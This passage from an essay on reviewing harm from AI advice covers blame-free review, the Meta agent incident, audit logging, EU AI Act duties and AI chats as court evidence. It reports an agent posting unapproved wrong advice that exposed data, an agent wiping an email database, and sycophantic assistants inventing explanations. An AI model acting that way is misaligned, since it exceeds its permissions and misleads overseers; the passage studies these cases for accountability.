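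The airline asks whether a peer *could* have made the error, while the NHS trust asks whether peers *would* have behaved in the same way. The difference can decide a case such as that of the consultant whose client lost money on a lease that an assistant had approved and the consultant had not read. Suppose the consultancy gives ten colleagues the same lease, the same approval and the same few minutes, without telling them about the loss, and three of them also pass it on unread. A peer could have made this error, but most would not have. An employer should choose between the two wordings before an incident, or it will be tempted to pick the one that suits its view of the employee.

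Even a clear result shows only what is normal in that workplace. If all ten colleagues had passed the lease on unread, the consultant would be excused, but the consultancy would have learned that nobody reads the leases. That result would not excuse the employer, which decided how much time its consultants had. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, based its *Decision making chart* on Reason's work. The chart takes account of this problem by treating some rule-breaking as caused by the system, for example when the instructions were unavailable or impossible to understand. Secretly using a banned assistant to meet impossible targets would also count.

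People can still be disciplined for deliberate acts. The American waiver for pilots does not cover intentional violations, crimes or a lack of competence. British Airways kept the right to discipline employees who took risks that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. By these standards, the consultant should not be punished for trusting an assistant that usually gave good answers, but could be for rewording the question until the assistant approved in order to avoid a compulsory check, or for deleting the conversation after the loss. Assuming that everyone meant well would not have helped at Krafton, where the chief executive was looking for a way out of a contract.

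The people who run the review should not decide on discipline. Reason lists keeping these two jobs separate as one of the main factors that led people to trust the aviation schemes. If reviewers find signs of deliberate wrongdoing, they should stop and hand that part to someone else.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

An incident at Meta, first reported by The Information, shows how a review of AI advice could work. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it gave other staff nearly two hours of access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by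 acting without permission*, a source knew of no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

The agent gave bad advice, but nothing in these reports suggests it was agreeing with a plan the employee already favoured. The case is therefore useful for the method of review, but not as an example of sycophancy.

People disagreed about who had failed. The Information called the agent "rogue" because it had acted without approval. Meta put more weight on the employee, saying the incident would not have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks" (ACS, *Meta AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue*). It also pointed out that a human could have given bad advice. Futurism's *Panic Stations* accused the company of shifting the blame to people. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had needed no special access to cause the breach,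 only a human who trusted its output (*Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*).

Meta's remark about human advisers is true, but it is a poor argument for blaming the employee. If a colleague's mistaken post could have exposed the same data, the system was unsafe, and Meta needed a safeguard against mistaken advice from both people and AI. The remark about knowing better describes what a more knowledgeable employee would have done, not why this one believed the advice. The post was labeled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A reviewer would have to ask the employee about this, since they may have missed the label or found such answers reliable before.

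The reports also conflict on facts that a timeline would settle. Engadget says the person who asked the question followed the advice, while other reports say only that another employee did. ACS says the agent found the question by itself, but The Information reports that an engineer had set it to work. ACS calls the incident's "Sev 1" rating Meta's highest, while The Decoder and ITPro call it the second-highest. ITPro reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), a public catalogue entry, uses cautious wording such as "reportedly" and "allegedly".

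Meta's own incident report is internal, so the table below shows how reviewers might write up the publicly reported facts. The repairs, owners and deadlines are invented.

| Cause | Reported or inferred | Repair | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could post an answer without the engineer's approval. | Reported | The forum rejects any agent's post that a named person has not approved. A test post confirms this. | Agent tools team, one week |
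| The employee had no easy way to tell that the advice was wrong. | Inferred | An agent's answer about access settings stays hidden until someone responsible for that system has checked it. | Forum team, one month |
| One employee's change could open sensitive data to unauthorised staff. | Inferred from the result | Before a change takes effect, the system lists who would gain access, and a second engineer has to approve it. | Data access team, two months |
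| Unauthorised access lasted nearly two hours. | Duration reported, lack of an early alert inferred | An alert reaches the security team within five minutes of such a change. A monthly drill checks this. | Security team, one month |
| Other issues contributed to the breach. | Reported by Engadget, without details | None until the reviewers have identified the issues | Head of the review, before it closes |

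The missing approval may not have mattered much, though it attracted the most attention. The first repair would have changed nothing if the engineer had just glanced at the answer and approved it. The third repair, which adds a second approval and a list of who would gain access, could have prevented the exposure whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

### An adviser that cannot give evidence

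Phil could explain what he had seen on the results page, and his colleagues could test his explanation by looking at the page themselves. An AI assistant can't be a witness in this way. In a new conversation it usually has no access to the old one, so if someone asks why it approved the lease, it gives a plausible reason without knowing what was said. If the reviewer continues the original conversation, the assistant can use the transcript, but it is still writing a new explanation, not recalling an old thought. A sycophantic assistant may also accept whatever explanation the reviewer suggests. It might apologise for flattering the owner if asked whether it had done so, or agree that it had relied on her sales forecast if asked about that instead.

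ACS describes an experiment at Northeastern University in which a researcher asked an AI agent to delete a secret email. The agent could not delete individual messages, so it reset the whole email program and destroyed the team's email database. It explained, "When no surgical solution exists, scorched earth is valid." The agent could have produced the same sentence after a simple error, so it does not prove a motive. A reviewer can treat such an explanation as a hypothesis, then change one condition at a time and run the task again. The replay test applies this method to endorsements.

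Unlike in most workplace reviews, an outside company may have to make the repair. Meta built its own agent and could change it. The software firm can rewrite its standing instructions, but only the laboratory can retrain the model. Aviation has a helpful arrangement for this under Annex 13. The country where the aircraft was built may send a representative to the investigation, with advisers proposed by the manufacturer. They can see the evidence and attend the tests, but must share what they know and keep the findings confidential until the investigators allow their release. That country also receives the draft report and has 60 days to comment.

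A software firm has no right to a laboratory's help unless its contract provides one. It could negotiate for a named contact, access to test results and a deadline for replies. A large laboratory may refuse these terms to a small customer, and even a laboratory that is willing to help may take months to retrain a model. So the firm should pair every repair it requests from the laboratory with one it can make itself. For example, it could stop the assistant from approving leases until a new version of the model has passed the firm's tests. Laboratories can also publish their own reviews, as OpenAI did after it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

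### Whether blamelessness protects the powerful

Critics can object that companies have the most to gain from a review that blames nobody. Suppose the software firm's head of product cancelled a $50,000 test of the assistant to save money. If the reviewers record this only as "insufficient testing", their report leaves out that a person chose to cancel it. The head of product then gets the same protection as a support worker who overlooked a complaint, and the owner still has no compensation.

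Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by recording decisions as well as conditions. The timeline can show that the head of product cancelled the test in February, along with the information they had and the pressure they were under. A review can name who had the authority without punishing them. The head of product can also be required to carry out the repair and report on it publicly.

Compensation and punishment, however, need a separate process, as in aviation. If the owner can't afford to sue and no regulator is interested, the objection is justified, because the firm's review may be the only one and it will have protected the firm. A firm that wants credit for its openness should give the owner the factual findings and let someone independent consider her claim.

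Just culture has a related weakness, because somebody has to decide which acts are unacceptable. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from a book by Dekker, discusses a 2003 European directive, since replaced, that protected people who reported aviation incidents from legal proceedings except in cases of gross negligence. The state both decided what counted as gross negligence and brought the prosecutions. An employer that judges its own staff has a similar conflict of interest. Dekker recommends involving people who know the "messy details" of the work and whom other practitioners trust. For the consultant who passed on the lease, that would mean other consultants who use the assistant under the same deadlines.

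### Whether a court can demand the review

A more practical objection is that an honest review could become the other side's best evidence. If the software firm writes that it never tested the assistant on leases, the shop owner's lawyer will want to use that statement against the firm.

Aviation law protects some of this material. A federal statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, bars anyone from using any part of a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, in a lawsuit for damages over something mentioned in the report. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court struck out a Board report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

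The protection covers the Board's conclusions but not the underlying facts. NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011) explains that courts may admit investigators' factual reports, and that investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give opinions. This keeps the Board out of lawsuits and prevents its views from influencing them too much, while the injured party can still find out what happened.

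Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes. The justice authorities can allow their release if they decide that disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. American courts can order the release of an unpublished cockpit recording to one of the parties if a fair trial requires it, but must limit its use to that case.

Medicine makes a similar distinction. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to specialist safety organisations, and those analyses are generally confidential and privileged in court. The patient's original medical records don't get this protection, so a hospital can't hide a mistake by attaching the records to its analysis. In England, the Health and Care Act 2022 created a "safe space" for what witnesses tell national healthcare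 safety investigators, although the High Court can order disclosure.

None of these laws covers a software firm reviewing its assistant's advice about a lease. The American rule that later safety measures don't prove an earlier fault may keep the repairs out of evidence, but many courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to them. Involving a lawyer may not protect the review either. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank had commissioned the report through its lawyers, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway.

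The firm should still hold the review despite this risk, but should write it carefully. The facts would normally come out in a lawsuit anyway, since the owner's lawyer can question the staff and ask for the test records. A firm that learns nothing may also face a second customer with the same complaint, and would then have to explain why it ignored the first. Reviewers should separate facts from opinions, mark what they have inferred, and leave out phrases such as "careless ignorance", which Google's workbook gives as an example of bad writing. The firm should take legal advice before the first interview. It should also tell employees truthfully that it will not punish honest mistakes but can't promise that a court will never read what they say.

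## Keeping records that make responsibility traceable

Replay tests and timelines are possible only if someone kept the right records before anything went wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case much like the shop owner's. A bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's risk assessors later find unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered among test records, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes an *audit trail*, a dated record that links each technical change to the person who authorised it.

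### What to log and who has it

For the lease case, the investigator would need these records.

| Record | What the investigator uses it for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | Reading how the owner asked and whether the answers shifted | Owner and software firm |
| Model version and settings | Replaying the question under the original conditions | Firm and laboratory |
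| The firm's standing instructions and any the owner added | Separating the firm's choices from the model's own tendencies | Firm (the owner can see only hers) |
| Documents the assistant retrieved, such as her books | Deciding how much her omissions matter | Firm |
| Memory notes from earlier conversations | Finding hints about her wishes, and replaying the question | Firm |
| Warnings shown, and where | Judging whether her reliance was reasonable | Firm |
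| The action taken, such as signing or paying a deposit | Deciding whether the "yes" changed anything | Owner, landlord and her bank |
| Test results, complaints and release approvals | Judging the companies and reviewing the incident | Each company has its own |

The firm can capture several of these at once by saving the exact text its software sends to the model each time. That text normally contains the standing instructions, retrieved documents and memory notes as well as the question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping complete inputs and outputs for this reason, along with times, version numbers and a log of system changes. It also recommends keeping any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, though it cautions that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. The firm has to log warnings separately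 because they appear on the owner's screen and never reach the model.

A version number is little use once the laboratory has retired that version. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model in the same environment after a serious incident. A small firm could ask for this in its contract with the laboratory.

The owner can usually copy her own conversation, and should as soon as she suspects a problem. In the EU and the UK, she can also ask a company for the personal data it has about her. That should include her messages and the memory notes, but perhaps not the firm's standing instructions. She may have to sue to get those. American courts let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. They can also order the laboratory to produce records even if she has not sued it. An employer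 can normally read the logs of a company account, but not those of an employee's personal account.

Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers partly because records from two companies are easier to match if both use the same reference number for the same question. They also want the trail to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that anyone can detect a later change. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so editing an old entry breaks every fingerprint that follows. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring such a trail on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard for one company to rewrite. This protection matters because the software firm keeps most of the evidence and has the most to lose from it. These methods can show that nobody altered an entry after the firm stored it, but not that the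 firm stored everything.

### A decision record kept by the user

Even a complete log doesn't include what the owner thought before she asked the assistant, but she can write that down herself in a few minutes. The entries below are invented examples.

| Entry | What the shop owner writes |
|---|---|
| My leaning before asking | About 80% likely to sign. I have wanted a shop on this street for years. |
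| The question as I put it | "Rent is $6,000 a month for five years and I expect sales of $40,000 a month. Is this lease sound?" |
| The strongest argument against | Sales at my first shop have fallen for three quarters, and my forecast assumes they recover. |
| Other checks | None. My accountant is away until Monday. A lease review would cost $500. |
| Who decided, and why | I did, alone. The assistant called the lease sound and the landlord wants an answer by Friday. |

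With this record, the investigator could have replayed her exact question, which was neutral, without guessing at its wording, and used her own figure of 80% instead of the 70% average for owners in her position. If 80% was accurate, at most 20% of the signatures from owners as keen as she was could be due to the endorsement. That share would be too small to support a civil claim comparing the "yes" with silence, although a clear warning might still have stopped her.

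The third entry counts most against her because it shows that she knew about the falling sales and left them out of her question. Without the record, she might have sincerely believed she hadn't noticed them. The omission would count less against her if the assistant could see her books. The last entry helps her because it lists the assistant's verdict as a reason for signing, which she would otherwise have to prove from memory.

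She should write the first and third entries before she asks, and email them to herself to date them. A record written after the shop closed would be much less useful, because she would already know which argument had mattered. Keeping a record may also improve the decision. If she has just written that her forecast depends on a recovery, she might ask the landlord to wait until Monday.

### Software that asks for reasons first

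The accounting software could collect this record by asking for the owner's leaning and reasons before showing its assessment. Some evidence suggests that this makes people more careful. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people, who had to swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that judges its product by customer ratings is likely to remove them.

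Asking the owner for her reasons first could also backfire with a sycophantic assistant, because it would learn what she wanted to hear. The software should store her leaning and keep it from the model until the model has given its assessment. It could then ask the model again with her leaning included. Comparing the two assessments would be a small replay test, run before she signed, when finding a difference could still save her money.

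Another design shows the opposing case before any verdict. In a 1984 study, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to assess research on both sides. People told to be as fair as possible still favoured research that supported their views. Those told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone against their views were much less biased. The study did not involve AI or a large sum of money, so it supports testing how the design affects customers' decisions. Listing risks also doesn't make the assistant's verdict more informative if it still approves 80% of unsound leases.

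### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. It does not expressly require other systems to save whole conversations, so a company might comply and still lack the records a replay test needs.

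*Article 19* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) requires a system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (on the Commission's website) requires the same of the deployer. These requirements apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

The Act uses "deployer" in a different sense. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, takes its definitions of "provider" and "deployer" from the Act. A provider includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software firm would be the provider, and the shop owner would be the deployer. If the duties covered her assistant,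 she would have to keep only the logs she controlled, and she might not control any.

The duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

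Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, education, employment, migration and essential services as examples of the sensitive uses. Advice on a shop lease is not among the examples. Most general assistants fall outside the duties because the duties depend mainly on what the provider intends a system to be used for. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on the provider's duties. Under a separate part of the Act, developers of general-purpose models already have to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. Those descriptions could help the software firm learn about sycophancy, but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to keep the owner's conversation.

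Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European draft was open for comment. The international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC), covers common logging capabilities and a shared way of describing events. The European draft covers how to choose which events to log, store the logs and protect privacy. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. The European draft is not specific to any sector, so the software firm could follow it voluntarily.

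### Chats as evidence in court

Good records can also hurt the people who keep them. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases. The newspaper's search probably missed others.

The ruling against Bradley Heppner explains why such chats are often not confidential. Prosecutors had charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, in which he had worked out possible defences after learning that he was a target. Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, considered two protections. The first, *attorney-client privilege*, covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that it did not apply, because:

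- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The chats were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others.
- Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Rakoff thought this perhaps a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers maintained that he had used it in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

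Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it. He also held that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. On that reasoning, Graciela Dela Torre may have given up the privilege in her lawyer's letter when she uploaded it to ChatGPT. OpenAI has since argued in a privacy lawsuit that its terms tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

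The second protection, the *work-product doctrine*, covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff limited it to work done by lawyers or at their request, but other judges have applied it more broadly. Potomac Law describes three such rulings. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a week before Rakoff's opinion, a Michigan federal court refused to make a plaintiff hand over her AI chats, reasoning that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado federal court protected the chats of a man representing himself. In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a Texas court rejected Rakoff's reasoning because telling something to ChatGPT does not disclose it to an opponent.

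This disagreement doesn't affect the shop owner, because the people in those cases were preparing for legal disputes, while she was asking whether to sign a lease. Neither protection covers an ordinary business question, so the software firm could demand her chats and decision record, and she could demand its logs.

Investigators need to keep records too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI to choose which documents she read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete set. Anyone who may have to testify about a replay test should therefore save every version of the question and every answer, including answers that did not fit the conclusion.

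### When deleting a chat becomes misconduct

People may normally delete old messages, but not once they should expect a lawsuit in which those messages would matter. The Delaware Court of Chancery imposed sanctions for breaking this rule in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2026). *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) explains that shareholders accused Vince McMahon, who controlled the wrestling company WWE, of steering its sale towards a friend's company. WWE's lawyers had told McMahon and others to keep their messages. Instead, they set the messaging app Signal to delete messages after hours or days.

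The court found that the defendants had acted recklessly and that their duty to keep messages about the sale began before the lawyers' notice about it, because they should already have expected litigation. As a sanction, the court will presume that certain facts are true unless the defendants disprove them with clear and convincing evidence. Federal courts impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records only if a party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

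Deleting AI chats can also lead to trouble. Changhan Kim's deleted chats added to suspicion about his motives in the Krafton case. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer, H. Gregory Harp, who filed a brief with four invented quotations, then deleted his ChatGPT account to destroy the evidence. The judge publicly reprimanded him, removed him from the case and suspended him from practice for six months.

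The software firm's duty to preserve records would begin, at the latest, when the owner complained and threatened to sue. It would then have to stop any automatic deletion of her conversation and of the instructions and settings the assistant used for it. Potomac Law advises companies to also preserve staff members' personal AI accounts and temporary chats, which some services delete after 30 days.

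### The cost of keeping and reading logs

Storing chat logs costs very little. As an illustration, suppose a company has 500 staff who each have 20 chats a day, and each chat takes up 10 kilobytes. The logs would take up 100 megabytes a day, or 25 gigabytes in a working year of 250 days. Even if retrieved documents made each record a hundred times larger, a year's logs would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

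Reading the records takes the most time. The staff produce 10,000 chats a day, so reviewing 1% of them at three minutes each takes five hours a day. A random sample is also a poor way to find risky endorsements. If 20 of the day's chats concern commitments above $50,000, a 1% sample will include one about every five days. Reviewing all 20 would take only one hour. The company would need a filter to find them, and the filter would miss some, but it would still find far more than the random sample.

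The harm to staff is harder to measure. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and quarrels with their managers, and an employer that reads everything will learn things it has no reason to know. Staff who feel watched may move to personal accounts, leaving the employer with no record. Article 26 will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but an ordinary chat assistant usually won't count as one. A sensible employer would open a conversation only after an incident or when a narrow filter flags it, log who opened it, and promise not to use chats to assess performance.

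Staff may also write entries to look good in the log, much as an executive might stage a consultation, and fill in "the strongest argument against" with a weak objection. Potomac Law mentions marking chats as privileged and using temporary chats as possible precautions. On Rakoff's reasoning, a label would not make a chat with a public service privileged. A temporary chat may protect a careless user, but it also removes the proof that a user asked a fair question and gave honest figures.

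### How long to keep them

Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. A business decision can take much longer than 30 days to fail. If the owner's shop closed 18 months after she signed, whether anyone could still read what the assistant had told her would depend on the retention period.

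| Retention choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | Nobody can leak or misuse the chats. | Nobody can check what the assistant answered. |
| 30 days | The firm can fix faults and deal with quick complaints. | Most failed business decisions come to light later. |
| Six months | This matches the EU minimum for high-risk systems. | It is still too short for a five-year lease. |
| Six years for everything | This covers the usual time limit in England for suing over negligence or a broken contract. | The firm builds up a large store of private conversations, which is hard to justify under data protection law. |
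| 30 days normally, six years for endorsements of large commitments | The firm keeps the evidence most likely to matter. | The firm has to recognise such endorsements and will miss some. |

The last choice seems best for the software firm. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an assistant helps with financial decisions. When the assistant endorses the owner's lease, the firm could also offer her a copy of the conversation with the model version and any warnings. She would then have her own evidence if the firm's filter missed the conversation or the firm went out of business.
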